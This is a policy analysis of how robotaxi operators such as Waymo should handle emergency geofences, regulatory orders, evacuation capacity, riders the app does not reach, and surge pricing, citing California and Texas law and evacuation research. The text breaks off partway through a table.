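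It is not clear how well the overrides work. In July 2026 Mayor Daniel Lurie wrote to California's transportation secretary about the Presidio gridlock. ABC7 San Francisco quotes him as saying that the overrides reportedly "did not work as designed". Lurie asked for overrides that work, more openness from start to finish whenever the city hosts a big event, and evidence that robotaxi fleets can cope with a large-scale incident. Waymo replied that it had successfully supported some of the city's biggest events and would keep working with city agencies, but the reply, as ABC7 reports it, did not address the overrides.

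The mayor's claim is second-hand and gives no number of failures, so it does not establish that the system is faulty. Some of the cars had run out of charge, so an override could not have moved them. Some officers may also never have learnt the procedure. These problems need different remedies, so the operator should log every override attempt, including who tried, what happened and how much charge the car had. It should also have police and firefighters try the override on a real car after any software update that affects it.

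### Penalties

Neither the statute nor the DMV's rules set a fine for ignoring a geofence. Under the California DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles*, the department can cut the number of cars, the service area or the hours of operation, or require a person in each car. It can also suspend or revoke the permit. Before 2026, those were its only options, according to the Assembly committee's analysis. A police officer who sees a robotaxi break a traffic law can issue a notice of noncompliance, which works as a report rather than a ticket. The company must pass it to the DMV within 72 hours, or within 24 if the officer marks it as urgent.

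SB 1246, which the committee considered in June 2026, proposed fines of $1,000 for a drivable car that obstructs traffic for more than five minutes and $10,000 for one that interferes with emergency operations. The industry's trade association wanted to see how the new rules worked first. The committee's analysts doubted that technicians could reach stalled cars within a fixed time in heavy traffic.

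In an emergency, fines have an advantage over permit restrictions because they penalize only the company. A restriction also takes service away from riders, so the DMV may hesitate to impose one when people need transport.

### Texas and the federal government

Texas tightened its rules in 2026 after robotaxis had blocked first responders. EMS1's *Texas tightens robotaxi rules after emergency response incidents* (2026) lists licensing, emergency response plans and stronger oversight among the new requirements. The underlying state law, Senate Bill 2807 of 2025, requires companies to get state authorisation before they operate commercially without drivers and to explain to first responders how to deal with the cars. It has no equivalent of California's two-minute deadline. An operator that works in both states should apply the California deadlines in Texas too, because emergency vehicles need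 clear streets in both states and the operator already has the staff and software to meet the deadlines.

The federal regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, deals mainly with vehicle safety and recalls, and leaves the management of emergency scenes to states and cities. Its decisions can still take cars off the road. California's rules allow the DMV to immediately suspend cars that are subject to an open federal recall of their self-driving technology. Federal law also limits what states can demand. In its analysis, the Assembly committee warns that federal law may override parts of SB 1246, and questions whether the highway patrol should set design standards for override systems.

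### Whether a fleet has to carry evacuees

Neither AB 1777 nor the DMV's rules require a robotaxi company to carry anyone. California's Civil Code requires a common carrier, a business that transports the public for pay, to accept customers if it is able to. Lawyers could dispute whether that covers a robotaxi company, and an operator that has suspended service would argue that it is unable to accept customers.

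The state can, however, take the cars. Section 8572 of California's Government Code lets the governor commandeer any private property or personnel the governor considers necessary during a state of emergency, and requires the state to pay their reasonable value. Many California cities and counties give their emergency directors a similar power over equipment by ordinance. Section 418.017 of the Texas Government Code lets the governor commandeer private property to cope with a disaster, also with compensation.

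These powers work better for buses than for robotaxis. A city that commandeers a bus can have its own driver operate it, but it cannot run several hundred driverless cars without the operator's dispatcher, maps and remote assistants. The California section also covers personnel, so the governor could in principle order the operator's staff to help. But if they have never practised an evacuation, the order won't achieve much in the first few hours. A blackout or an attack may also be over before the governor signs a declaration.

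A contract signed before an emergency would work better. It could specify which places the fleet will serve, who can activate the plan, who pays, and who is liable for injuries. New South Wales's agreement with Uber on fares shows that a government and a ride company can settle emergency terms in advance.

### The November freeway order

An operator can only promise what its permits allow, and those permits can change quickly. The DMV's freeway order of 11 November covers Waymo's permits for paid service and for driverless testing, according to *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026).

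The department's spokesman, Jonathan Groveman, told KQED (*'Hazard to Public Safety'*, 2026) that the cars' "recurring incursions" into active construction zones endangered the public. The attempt to pass highway patrol cars on Interstate 280 also contributed to the decision. Groveman said Waymo had already been under restrictions and had made corrections after similar incidents on 18 May. The department will lift the order when Waymo demonstrates effective corrective action.

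California DMV's *Article 3.7. Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* defines an imminent hazard by the likelihood of severe injury if cars keep running before an investigation is complete, so the department need not wait for an injury. Waymo pointed out that there had been no injury or collision at the Route 101 construction site (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*), but that doesn't answer the department's case. The repetition is the best evidence for the order because it suggests that the first round of corrections had not worked.

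An appeal would probably take longer than the emergency itself. The company has five days to request a hearing, the department then has up to 21 days to hold it, and the restriction stays in force in the meantime. In a declared emergency, the governor could suspend the restriction sooner under section 8571 of the Government Code, which covers state agency orders that would hinder the response.

But an evacuation would be a bad time to lift this restriction. Police close ramps, reverse lanes and hold traffic back, creating situations much like those Waymo's cars had just misread. The governor should leave the restriction in place until Waymo has shown on closed roads that its cars obey such controls.

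Losing freeways changes what the fleet can usefully do. The table applies the throughput formula to a fleet of 300 cars, with two riders per trip and ten minutes for loading and unloading. All the numbers are invented.

| Trip | Cycle time | People per hour |
|---|---|---|
| 20 miles by clear freeway, at 50 miles per hour | 58 minutes | 621 |
| 20 miles by freeway, outbound traffic at 15 miles per hour | 114 minutes | 316 |
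| 20 miles by surface streets, at 20 miles per hour | 130 minutes | 277 |
| 3 miles to a bus pickup point, at 15 miles per hour | 34 minutes | 1,059 |

The ban more than halves throughput while the freeway is clear but reduces it only slightly once outbound traffic jams, so it affects early departures most. It also makes some trips impossible at any hour. For example, the Bay Bridge between San Francisco and Oakland is part of Interstate 80, and no surface street runs beside it. While the ban lasts, the fleet should mainly take people to buses, trains and shelters. In the example, this moves nearly four times as many people as long trips on surface streets, if there are enough buses to carry them onwards.

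The same advice applies for now in the three markets outside California where, according to Aguilar Prieto, Waymo had offered freeway rides before the pause.

### Orders to stop and orders to serve

Operators should obey stop orders at once but confirm orders to serve before acting on them. Obeying a false order to keep out of a street makes some riders wait longer, while ignoring a real one may delay an ambulance. When the order is to send cars somewhere, obeying is the greater risk, because a false or mistaken order can take riders into a fire or add two hundred cars to the only road out. The following defaults are proposals, and operators should agree on them with the local agencies.

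| Order | When to act | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| Leave or avoid a few blocks | At once | Call the agency back afterwards |
| Leave a whole district or city | Within two minutes | Call the agency back while the cars are receiving their instructions |
| Stop or move one car, from an officer beside it | At once | Look at the officer and the road through the car's cameras |
| Carry people from a named place | After confirmation | Pickup point, route, destination, end time and person in charge |
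| Enter a closed area to fetch people | After confirmation from the agency that closed it | The same details, and a second way out |

An operator may have to decline a genuine order to serve, for instance if its cars can't drive through smoke. It should tell the agency immediately, so that the agency can send a bus.

### People waiting inside the zone and riders already aboard

Suppose police draw a geofence around a burning building, and 40 people inside the geofence are waiting for robotaxis. The operator can cancel their rides, send the cars in anyway, or pick the riders up at the edge. Cancelling is simple and keeps the streets clear, but may strand people trying to escape. Sending the cars in violates the police order and may block the fire engines those people need.

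By default, the operator should send no more cars into the zone and should direct each rider to a pickup point just outside it, while keeping the rider's place in the queue. The walk from the centre takes about four minutes if the zone has a radius of 1,000 feet, but more than twenty if the radius is a mile, which is too long in smoke and impossible for some people. In that case, the operator should immediately ask the agency for a corridor or a bus. It should also tell the agency where people are waiting, with their permission if there is time to ask, because its list of requests may be the best information available about who is still inside.

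The case is less clear for empty cars already inside the zone. The law requires them to leave but doesn't require them to leave empty. A car can take a rider who is beside it and ready to get in, as long as it doesn't block the road, but it should not circle the block looking for one.

The statute makes no exception for cars with riders aboard. If a car is carrying a rider inside the zone when the order arrives, it should normally drive out by the shortest open route, and a remote assistant should tell the rider why. Letting the rider out immediately would free the car soonest but put a person on foot in the danger area, and finishing the trip as planned might take the car across the whole zone. Once outside the zone, the rider can choose a new destination. If every exit has closed, the car should park clear of the emergency vehicles, and staff should tell the agency that somebody is inside.

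A car whose destination is inside the zone should stop at the edge. Some riders will be trying to reach a child or a parent and may decide to walk in. The operator cannot prevent that, but it should offer to wait, take them elsewhere, or connect them to the emergency services.

### Orders that conflict and orders that may be fake

Two agencies can give incompatible orders. Police might tell the fleet to leave a district by its northern road while the fire department reserves that road for its engines. The operator can't reliably resolve the conflict by following the latest order, which may rest on older information, or the more senior agency, because the statute does not rank the officials it lists. Obeying both agencies' prohibitions is usually safest, because a car that avoids the areas they have closed rarely harms either agency's work.

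When two agencies' orders conflict, the fleet operator should by default apply every "keep out" order, tell both agencies about the conflict, ask who commands the incident, and follow that person's decision. If the combined orders leave a car no way out, it should pull over out of the way until somebody answers. An instruction from an officer standing beside a car should override a geofence for that car, since the officer can see what is in the road.

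Permit limits should be handled differently from disagreements at the scene. If a police officer waves a Waymo car onto a freeway, the car should pull over and call remote assistance. The officer or a member of the company's staff can then drive it manually if there is no other way out. The operator also answers to two state agencies, the DMV and the Public Utilities Commission. Inside Global Tech notes that the DMV's new rules leave the commission's separate requirements for robotaxis unchanged. Permission from one agency does not remove a restriction from the other.

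Fake orders are a risk because the law lets officials use any "commonly available" means of communication, which could include an ordinary phone call. The DMV's rules require companies to defend their cars against false control commands, but the two-minute deadline leaves little time for checks. An operator could verify each order before obeying it, which would protect service but could delay its response to a shooting. If it obeyed every order without checking, one hoaxer could stop its service across a city.

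The size of the area an order covers should determine whether the operator obeys it before verifying it. Waymo's San Francisco fleet has more than 1,200 cars, and its service area extends well beyond the city. Even if all of them were inside the city's roughly 121 square kilometres, a circle with a radius of 1,000 feet would contain only about three on average. A hoax covering a circle that size would displace more cars downtown, where they cluster, but still a small part of the fleet. The operator should therefore obey any message about a small area first and verify it afterwards, lifting the geofence if the agency denies having sent it. A fake order for the whole city could affect hundreds of cars. If the operator can't verify a citywide order within two minutes, it should stop new pickups and park empty cars, but let riders finish their trips while staff keep calling the agency.

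If the citywide order proves genuine, this response may not fully comply with the statute. The fleet operator can avoid that choice by agreeing on call-back numbers and passwords with each agency when it opts in, and by testing them regularly.

### When no order comes, and when an order looks wrong

In a large emergency, authorities will often issue no order, because dispatchers have more urgent work than writing to robotaxi companies and the phone network may be down. An operator that waits for instructions defers to authorities who may not know where its cars are, while one that acts alone may withdraw when people need it. By default, an operator should follow the thresholds in its own plan and tell the city's emergency centre what it is doing. Without an order, it should not assume that it can carry on as usual or that it must withdraw. Cars that can move safely and are not in anyone's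 way should keep serving.

An order can also be plainly harmful. A dispatcher might swap two digits and close the streets around a shelter instead of those around the fire, or tell cars to leave by a flooded road. The operator can obey exactly, refuse, or obey the safe part while it queries the rest. Officials often know things that the operator doesn't, such as where a gunman is, and they cannot run an emergency if each operator decides which orders make sense. But obeying an obvious mistake can send people towards the danger.

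The DMV's rules require a company to certify that its cars are designed to obey traffic law except when departing from it is necessary for the safety of their occupants or other road users. This exception is a weak basis for ignoring a geofence, since it concerns how a car responds to situations on the road. It better supports a single car that will not drive into deep water.

By default, the operator should therefore keep cars out of the area named in the order, even if it thinks the order is a mistake, and call the agency immediately. For the misplaced zone, cars would drop people at the edge of the closed streets until the dispatcher corrects the message. The operator should depart from a stop order only to avoid immediate physical danger to people in or near a particular car, and only for that car. A duty manager should make the decision, tell the agency at once and record the reason.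 Believing that the fleet could help more people by staying is not enough, because the operator cannot see what the responders need the street for.

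## Planning an evacuation: how many people the fleet can move, and whom it would miss

A first estimate of how many people a fleet can move in an evacuation multiplies its throughput by the time available:

people moved = available vehicles × riders per vehicle × (time available ÷ cycle time)

In an invented example, a fleet of 640 cars has six hours to move people. Each car carries three riders and takes 90 minutes per cycle, so it can make four trips, and the fleet moves 640 × 3 × 4 = 7,680 people. On the same cycle, 48 buses with 40 seats each would move just as many.

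As in the Presidio example, the buses would also need much less road. The robotaxis make about 427 trips out of the area every hour, compared with 32 for the buses. If the road out can carry 1,500 vehicles an hour, the robotaxis use more than a quarter of its capacity. But the robotaxis are already in the city, can stop at people's doors, and don't need 48 drivers who are willing to go back into the danger area three times, as the buses do.

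Most real fleets are smaller than the one in the example. The table shows how many people each of Waymo's local fleets could move if every car were available, based on Bloomberg's September estimates of fleet size and the same three riders per trip and four trips per car.

| Area | Cars | People in six hours | Buses that would move as many |
|---|---|---|---|
| San Francisco | 1,200 | 14,400 | 90 |
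| Los Angeles | 900 | 10,800 | 68 |
| Austin | 300 | 3,600 | 23 |
| Houston | 50 | 600 | 4 |

Most of these fleet sizes are lower bounds, but even if Houston's fleet were twice as large, eight buses could move as many people. A city should arrange its buses before it negotiates with a robotaxi company.

### Feeding buses

The fleet carries more people if it only feeds buses, as the freeway example showed, but then the number of buses limits how many people get out. With a 20-minute cycle, each car in the example makes 18 trips in six hours, and the fleet carries 34,560 people. But they remain in or near the danger area until a bus takes them onward. A bus on the 90-minute cycle moves 160 people in six hours, so the city would need 216 buses to move them all.

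If the city has only 48 buses, about 143 cars can fill them. The other 497 can drive people all the way out, which adds 5,964 people and brings the total to 13,644. Each further bus takes out 160 people but needs about three cars to fill it. Those cars could have driven out 36 people, so the bus adds about 124. The operator therefore has to know how many buses and drivers the city can really provide before it splits the fleet. It should also save the short rides for people who can't walk to a stop.

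Kerb space limits this plan too. At full scale, 1,920 cars would arrive at the stops every hour, and a full bus would leave every 25 seconds. If each car takes two minutes to unload, the cars would occupy 64 spaces at all times. No single stop could handle this traffic, so the city would have to spread the buses over many stops.

### What to subtract

The estimate of 7,680 already accounts for the empty drive back. The 90 minutes include 40 in each direction and ten for loading and unloading. The table shows how the total changes if a planner forgets the return trip or if other common problems arise. All the numbers are invented.

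| Assumption added at each step | Cars running | Cycle (minutes) | People in six hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| No return trip | 640 | 50 | 13,824 |
| Empty return | 640 | 90 | 7,680 |
| Outbound traffic at half speed | 640 | 130 | 5,317 |
| 15% of cars charging | 544 | 130 | 4,519 |
| A closed road adds 15 minutes each way | 544 | 160 | 3,672 |

If each car carries two people instead of three, because of luggage, pets or small households, the last figure falls to 2,448. The operator should promise the city a figure near the bottom of the table. It should also check that the last trip can be finished in time, since the formula counts partial trips, whose riders would not have reached safety.

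Ordinary rush-hour data will probably make the cycle look too short. *Macroscopic Traffic Flow Network Modeling For Wildfire Evacuation* (2026), which models traffic during the 2023 fire in Lahaina, Hawaii, says evacuation traffic behaves differently because smoke reduces visibility, people drive more cautiously on routes they don't know, and their cars are full of belongings. In Lahaina, gridlock reportedly trapped vehicles as the fire spread. *A Graph Learning Approach for Network-Wide Real-Time Traffic Flow Prediction* (2026) adds that evacuees share the road with everyday traffic and emergency vehicles, and treats it as an open question whether a model trained on routine traffic can predict a real evacuation. Once the evacuation is under way, a robotaxi operator can measure how long its own cars are taking instead of relying on predictions. It should recalculate its capacity every 15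 minutes or so and tell the city when the number falls.

Officials sometimes reverse a road's inbound lanes so that traffic can leave on both sides, as they did on the Pacific Coast Highway during the 2018 Woolsey Fire, according to *Review of California Wildfire Evacuations from 2017 to 2019* (Wong, Broader and Shaheen, 2020). This makes the drive out faster, but an empty robotaxi may have no way back in. If each of the 640 cars can make only one trip, the fleet moves 1,920 people. Before a hurricane, the operator should ask the highway authority which lanes it plans to reverse and when, and whether it will keep an inbound lane open for returning buses and robotaxis.

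With a day's warning, the operator can fully charge every car before the evacuation begins. After that, its cars may have to compete with evacuees' electric cars for chargers. *Dynamic Deployment of Mobile Charging Trucks During Natural Disaster Evacuation* (2026) notes that agencies have placed transportable chargers along evacuation routes in recent hurricanes, and proposes moving them as demand changes. An operator could bring its own chargers to the place where its cars drop off passengers, so that the cars can recharge outside the danger area and away from the depot, which may lose power.

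A weather suspension like those in May leaves no vehicles available. Waymo suspended service in the Bay Area on 18 November 2026 because of heavy rain and flooding, according to CBS News' *Bay Area Waymo robotaxi service suspended amid storm, flooding* (2026). ABC News' *Waymo pausing service in San Francisco Bay Area* (2026) reports that it paused again five days later, before the storms forecast for Thanksgiving had arrived. According to a federal recall report quoted by the trade site EVwire, since April Waymo's cars have had to avoid conditions with a raised risk of flooded, higher-speed roads.

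In a hurricane, the time available ends when the operator withdraws its cars, which may be long before landfall. Suppose officials order an evacuation 30 hours before landfall, people take three hours to get ready, and the operator stops service 12 hours before landfall. The fleet then has 15 hours to move people. If the operator waits for the evacuation order before deciding when to stop, the city can't calculate this time in advance.

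### What evacuation simulations assume

Simulations of driverless evacuation give encouraging results, but the most relevant one used vehicles much larger than today's robotaxis. Sevim, Guo and Ozguven (2025), in *A Simulation-Based Framework for Leveraging Shared Autonomous Vehicles to Enhance Disaster Evacuations*, simulated all 137,265 residents of Sumter County, Florida, leaving before a hurricane. In the baseline, everyone left in private cars carrying five people each. In other runs, driverless shuttles carrying 25 people each took a growing share of the residents who were over 85, had a disability or spoke little English.

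| Vulnerable residents who go by shuttle | Shuttles | Private cars | Total travel time | Congestion index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 27,453 | baseline | baseline |
| 20% | 424 | 25,982 | +1.6% | +10.4% |
| 60% | 936 | 23,040 | −21.6% | −7.6% |
| 100% | 1,492 | 20,100 | −35.6% | −16.5% |

Sevim and colleagues credit much of the improvement to rerouting, since each shuttle looks for a better route every 60 seconds. But the last run also has 21% fewer vehicles on the road than the baseline, and the design doesn't separate the two effects. The shuttles also had lower travel times than conventional buses that carried the same 25 people, but the simulated buses could not reroute, accelerated more slowly and kept larger gaps from the vehicle ahead. A bus driver with a live traffic map could gain some of the same advantage.

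In another run, everyone in the county leaves by shuttle, and mean travel time falls by 91%, to 115 seconds. That can't be the time for a whole trip, because covering the reported average distance at the reported average speed would take about 15 minutes. Sevim and colleagues call this run an extreme case.

Sevim and colleagues also tested a network with flooded roads. Closures on Interstate 75, a turnpike ramp and a city street greatly lengthened the evacuation when everyone drove, but made little difference when there were shuttles. To keep the simulation going, the software removed vehicles from gridlock and put them back later. Real cars would have stayed stuck, so the results may understate the harm from road closures.

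Two other assumptions matter even more to an operator. The simulation assumes that the county has as many shuttles as it needs and that no one waits for one. It also adds up the vulnerable groups as if nobody belonged to more than one, although many people over 85 have a disability.

Replacing the shuttles with robotaxis would increase traffic instead of reducing it. In the baseline, the 36,774 people in the three vulnerable groups fill about 7,355 private cars. Robotaxis carrying three people at a time would need 12,258 trips to move them, plus the empty drives back. If each robotaxi made four trips, the county would need 3,065 of them, more than twice Waymo's San Francisco fleet.

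The reason to use robotaxis in an evacuation is therefore that they can carry people who have no other way to leave, not that they reduce congestion. The Sumter simulation can't measure the benefit to these people, because its baseline gives every resident a seat in a private car.

### Planning with buses

Researchers have studied evacuation by bus for longer. Bish modelled the evacuation of people who have no car in *Planning for a bus‐based evacuation* (2011). In *Branch and Bound Algorithms for the Bus Evacuation Problem* (2013), Goerigk, Grün and Heßler define the task as collecting people by bus from fixed points and taking them to shelters with limited space, so that the last person gets out as early as possible. This differs from planning an ordinary delivery round because a bus may have to visit the same point several times, as *GREAT-EER* (2026) explains, and because a nearby shelter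 is no use once it is full.

*Vehicle Routing for Emergency Evacuations* (2013), a Virginia Tech dissertation, studies evacuations in which people keep arriving at the pickup points and the planner minimises their total waiting time. This goal can favour different routes from the goal of getting the last person out early, so the choice between them affects whether near or far areas get vehicles first.

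Robotaxis can carry the people left over after buses fill up. Suppose 90 people are waiting at a pickup point and each bus holds 40. Two buses leave full, and a third would make the trip for only ten people. Four robotaxis could take those ten, and the third bus could go where 40 people are waiting. The dispatcher needs live counts of the people at each pickup point and the free places at each shelter, which ride requests alone don't provide.

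### Evacuating in phases

Officials can also order the most endangered zone to leave first and the others later. Suppose each of three zones has 4,000 cars, and the road out carries 2,000 vehicles an hour. Getting all 12,000 cars out takes six hours whatever the order. If everyone sets off in the first hour, the most endangered people queue with everyone else, and some may take nearly six hours to get out. If their zone goes first, they are all out within two hours.

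Phasing helps a robotaxi fleet in a similar way. If all 7,680 people in the first example ask for a car at once, 1,920 get one immediately and the last group waits four and a half hours. If each zone had its own departure time, most people could wait at home, and the operator could move its cars to the next zone in advance.

Zone plans depend on people following them. After three California fires, Wong and colleagues found that between 29% and 75% of surveyed people without a mandatory evacuation order left anyway, while 3% to 13% of those with an order stayed. The survey samples were small and self-selected, but a planner should still expect some people to leave before their zone's turn. Evacuating zones in turn suits hurricanes and distant fires, but a nearby fire can move faster than the schedule. In the 2018 Camp Fire, which destroyed Paradise, many people had to flee on foot.

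Simple evacuation plans may work better than ones that seem more efficient in theory. *Large-Scale Zone-Based Evacuation Planning* (2020) tested plans first in a coarse traffic model and then in a simulator that follows individual vehicles. For large populations, some plans with extra restrictions, such as routes that merge but never split, did worse in the coarse model but better in the detailed simulator. The study assumes that every household has a vehicle, and suggests using on-demand transport to collect people without one.

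### How many evacuees would share a ride

The capacity estimate assumes three riders per car. An operator can reach that average only if many households have three or more people, or if strangers share cars.

The best evidence from wildfires is about whether evacuees would offer seats in their own cars, not about dispatched fleets. In *Current State of the Sharing Economy and Evacuations*, Wong and Shaheen (2019) surveyed people affected by the October and December 2017 fires and the 2018 Carr Fire.

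| Evacuees' answers | October 2017 | December 2017 | Carr Fire, 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number who answered | 37 | 175 | 254 |
| Extremely likely to offer a ride before leaving | 62% | 37% | 48% |
| Extremely likely to offer a ride on the way out | 65% | 59% | 72% |
| Used Uber, Lyft or a similar service to evacuate | 0% | 1.1% | 0.8% |

An operator can't infer from these percentages how many people would accept a stranger in their robotaxi. The respondents were also wealthier, better educated and more often white than their neighbours, and people don't always act during a fire as they said they would in a survey. The share who used a ride service was tiny partly because few such services operated in those areas.

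Trust seems to make a large difference to willingness to share. Wong, Walker and Shaheen (2020), in *Role of Trust and Compassion in Willingness to Share*, modelled the answers from December 2017 and the Carr Fire and found that willingness differed by 30 to 55%, depending on the scenario, between a population with high trust and compassion and one with little of either. They also cite a Chinese survey in which 83% of people without cars said they would take shared transport in a hypothetical disaster. That question is closer to what an operator needs to know, but the respondents had never been through a disaster.

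The empty seats in private cars are still worth a city's attention. Suppose 10,000 households drive out. At the lowest shares in the survey, 54% would have at least two free seats, and 59% of those would be willing to stop on the way. Those willing could take about 6,400 people without adding a vehicle to the road, which is not far below what 640 robotaxis could move in six hours.

The obstacle is the detour, because most of the drivers would be willing to add only less than half an hour to their trip, and a sizeable number less than ten minutes. Robotaxis could bring people to a car park beside the evacuation route, where drivers with empty seats could pick them up. Police or volunteers would need to be there, because drivers and passengers would be trusting strangers.

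An operator should plan for its own cars using the group sizes in its trip records, and count any sharing as extra capacity. Riders are more likely to agree to share if the app tells them that sharing will get them a car sooner.

### People an app does not reach

When Hurricane Katrina struck New Orleans, an estimated 200,000 to 300,000 people there had no reliable transport of their own, and the city's evacuation plans had no process for moving them, according to Wong and Shaheen. A fleet of 640 robotaxis moving 7,680 people every six hours would need six and a half days to move 200,000, but a hurricane warning gives about 36 hours. New Orleans has since set up pickup points served by city buses. Such planning is still unusual. In 2018 research cited by Wong and Shaheen, a third of the 50 largest US cities had no evacuation plan, and fewer than half of the existing plans mentioned people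 without cars or other vulnerable groups.

The Eaton Fire of January 2025, near Los Angeles, killed people who had too little warning or could not leave by themselves. The evacuation order for western Altadena took hours to arrive, according to a news report cited in *Wildfire Evacuation Analysis Using Facebook Data* (2026), and nearly all the deaths were there. Anthony Mitchell, an amputee who used a wheelchair, and his son Justin, who had cerebral palsy, died while waiting for an ambulance, according to their family. An ordinary robotaxi might not have helped them, because they needed a vehicle they could use and people to get them out of the house.

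Car ownership figures also miss some people who need a ride. *Strategizing Equitable Transit Evacuations* (2024) points out that car owners may be unable to reach their cars in a disaster. A family's only car may be with a parent at work, or in a garage whose electric door won't open.

Waymo normally takes ride requests through its app, so a rider needs a suitable phone, a working connection, an account and usually a payment card. When the service opened to everyone in San Antonio, San Diego and Tampa in October, Waymo invited people to download the app and hail a car (*From the road*, 2026).

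Wong and Shaheen held focus groups with 37 people from vulnerable groups who had been through wildfires. Half of the older people and 63% of those on low incomes had used a ride service before, compared with 30% of the disability group and none of the Spanish speakers. Each group had only eight to ten people, so the percentages are unreliable, but they show how an operator could miss people who never appear in its data. *Can Sharing Economy Platforms Increase Social Equity for Vulnerable Populations*, which draws on the same discussions, found that ten of 18 vulnerable groups faced at least three major obstacles to using shared transport and housing in a disaster.

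All four focus groups doubted that drivers would turn up. Robotaxis remove that worry. But people also doubted that vehicles could get close enough to the fire, and that may be harder for driverless cars than for human drivers.

Phones can fail for everyone at once. Wong and colleagues report that the Camp Fire destroyed telephone lines, and that a deliberate power cut during the 2019 Kincade Fire made both mobile and landline calls very difficult. During an evacuation, a lack of requests from a district may mean that the network is down, but an ordinary dispatch system would treat it as a lack of demand and send the cars elsewhere. If requests from a district under an evacuation order drop well below normal, the operator should assume an outage until somebody has checked, and keep cars at that district's pickup points.

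People who stay in their wheelchairs may be unable to use robotaxis at all. In July 2026, Tesla said it was developing a robotaxi for them, and EVwire commented that no US operator had solved this problem yet. Waymo has offered accessible vans with human drivers in some cities, but those drivers may be evacuating too. Even with a ramp, some passengers need another person to fasten the chair. Operators should tell the city exactly which passengers their cars can't take, so that it can reserve accessible vans for them. Robotaxis can still reduce the number of people who need those vans. Suppose 200 people are on the list for an accessible van, and half of them can sit in an ordinary car if someone helps them in. Sending robotaxis and helpers for those 100 would leave only the other 100 for the vans.

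A car that can't leave its service area also misses everyone outside it. In September, Waymo's service area in Houston covered 130 square kilometres, about 8% of the city. The operator should give the emergency centre a map of the addresses it can't reach and update it whenever the service area changes. Otherwise, officials may assume that Waymo serves all of Houston.

### Finding people who need a ride

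City agencies can find these people through an assistance registry, by telephone, at fixed pickup points or by knocking on doors. Each method works best with a different amount of warning.

| Method | Warning needed | Whom it reaches best | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assistance registry | A day or more | Disabled and older people at known addresses | Many never register, and entries go out of date |
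| Telephone request | Several hours | People without a smartphone or card | Fails with the network, and lines get busy |
| Fixed pickup point | About an hour, if the site is ready | People who can walk, including visitors | Misses people who can't get there |
| Door-to-door sweep | Several hours, or many teams | People who have not heard the order | Needs a lot of staff in the danger area |

A registry lets officials match people with suitable vehicles before an emergency. It can record that somebody uses a powered wheelchair, depends on oxygen or has a dog. Texas has a statewide one, the State of Texas Emergency Assistance Registry, which warns people that registering does not guarantee help. A person who expects a pickup may turn down a neighbour's offer, so the city should phone everyone on the list as soon as an evacuation looks likely and tell them which vehicle will come or that they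 need another way out.

Taking ride requests by phone helps people who don't use apps, but it requires staff. If a call lasts four minutes, one person can answer 15 an hour, so 3,000 calls in two hours would need 100 people. The operator should not take these people from remote assistance or the first-responder hotline. Call takers also need to speak the languages common in the city. A rider without the app can't unlock the car, so the operator needs another way to let them in, such as a short code or a staff member who opens the door remotely.

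Fixed pickup points are the best general solution for people who can walk. *A Transit-Based Evacuation Model for Metropolitan Areas* describes a planning tool that first chooses pickup points based on where evacuees are and then sets routes and timetables. In their simulation, Sevim and colleagues aimed for stops within about 500 feet of homes and 800 to 1,000 feet apart. This spacing is convenient but requires many stops. Even at 1,000 feet apart, each square mile needs about 28, so a service area of 50 square miles needs 1,400. With stops half a mile apart, the same area needs about 200, and on a regular street grid nobody has to walk more than half a mile. People who can't walk that far should be able to ask for a car at their door.

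Each pickup point needs a marshal, a trained person with a tablet who can order cars, open their doors and record how many people are waiting. With a marshal present, riders don't need a phone, a card or an account. The marshal can also help someone with a walker into the car, and use a radio if the mobile network fails. Before an emergency, the operator needs to build and test an account that lets marshals order cars without a rider's details.

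Door-to-door sweeps reach people who would otherwise hear nothing. In the three fires that Wong and colleagues surveyed, 30% to 42% of respondents who had a mandatory order heard it from an official in person, while reverse 911 calls, which agencies make to residents' phones, reached 8% in one fire and 39% in another. But if a team of two needs three minutes per home, reaching 5,000 homes in five hours takes 50 teams. Sweeps should therefore start with registered addresses where nobody answers the phone, care homes, and districts where the network is down. The teams should have the same account as the marshals, so that they can order an ordinary car for anyone who can ride in one and move on to the next door.

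## Setting fares when demand exceeds supply

Ride-hailing software normally raises fares when requests outnumber cars, a practice called surge pricing. A higher fare leads some riders to give up or wait and, on a platform with human drivers, some drivers to start work. An operator can't add robotaxis, so it can't simply copy the fare rules that Uber and Lyft developed.

### What Uber's data show

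When cars ran short, Uber's app multiplied the standard fare by a number such as 1.5, and riders had to accept the higher fare before the app sent their request to drivers. *The Effects of Uber's Surge Pricing* (Hall, Kendrick and Nosko) compares how this worked on two busy nights in New York.

When a sold-out concert ended at Madison Square Garden on 21 March 2015, up to four times as many people as usual opened the app nearby. Fares rose to between 1.2 and 1.8 times normal for 35 of the next 75 minutes. Requests rose much less than app openings, and the number of drivers in the area as much as doubled. Riders waited 2.6 minutes on average, and the share of requests that ended in a ride did not fall.

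On New Year's Eve, less than three months earlier, the surge software had failed across the city from 1:24 to 1:50 a.m. Fares near Madison Square Garden dropped from 2.7 times normal to the standard rate, and riders quickly took the available cars. According to the abstract of the study by Hall and colleagues, expected waits rose to 8 minutes and 25% of requests went unfulfilled. CBS News' *Uber defends surge pricing with NYC case study* instead reported a completion rate under 25%. The abstract is the better source for a number, but the body of the paper says that most riders got no ride, which fits the CBS report better. Service clearly deteriorated, but it is uncertain by how much.

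Hall and Kendrick worked for Uber. Nosko, an economist at the University of Chicago, took no payment from the company but relied on its data. The study also covers only two nights, which is very little evidence. Hall and colleagues concede that the concert doesn't prove that higher fares brought the drivers, who may have come because they knew when it would end. They calculate that drivers would have earned 13% less without the surge, a difference probably too small to explain by itself why the number of drivers doubled. On New Year's Eve, the same fault that stopped the surge also stopped Uber from recording how many drivers were working. The study is therefore more convincing about riders, whom a robotaxi operator's fares can still influence, than about drivers.

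### The wild goose chase

Cheap fares can also reduce the number of rides that a fleet completes. Castillo, Knoepfle and Weyl (2017), in *Surge Pricing Solves the Wild Goose Chase*, explain how this happens when the software immediately sends a car to everyone who asks. As idle cars run out, pickups take longer, which leaves even fewer idle cars for the next request. For a fixed number of cars,

rides per minute = (cars in service − idle cars) ÷ (minutes per ride + minutes to reach the rider)

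The table applies this to an invented fleet of 300 cars scattered over 400 square kilometres. Each ride lasts 15 minutes, and cars drive to pickups in a straight line at 30 kilometres per hour.

| Idle cars | Minutes to reach a rider | Cars driving to a pickup | Cars carrying riders | Rides per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
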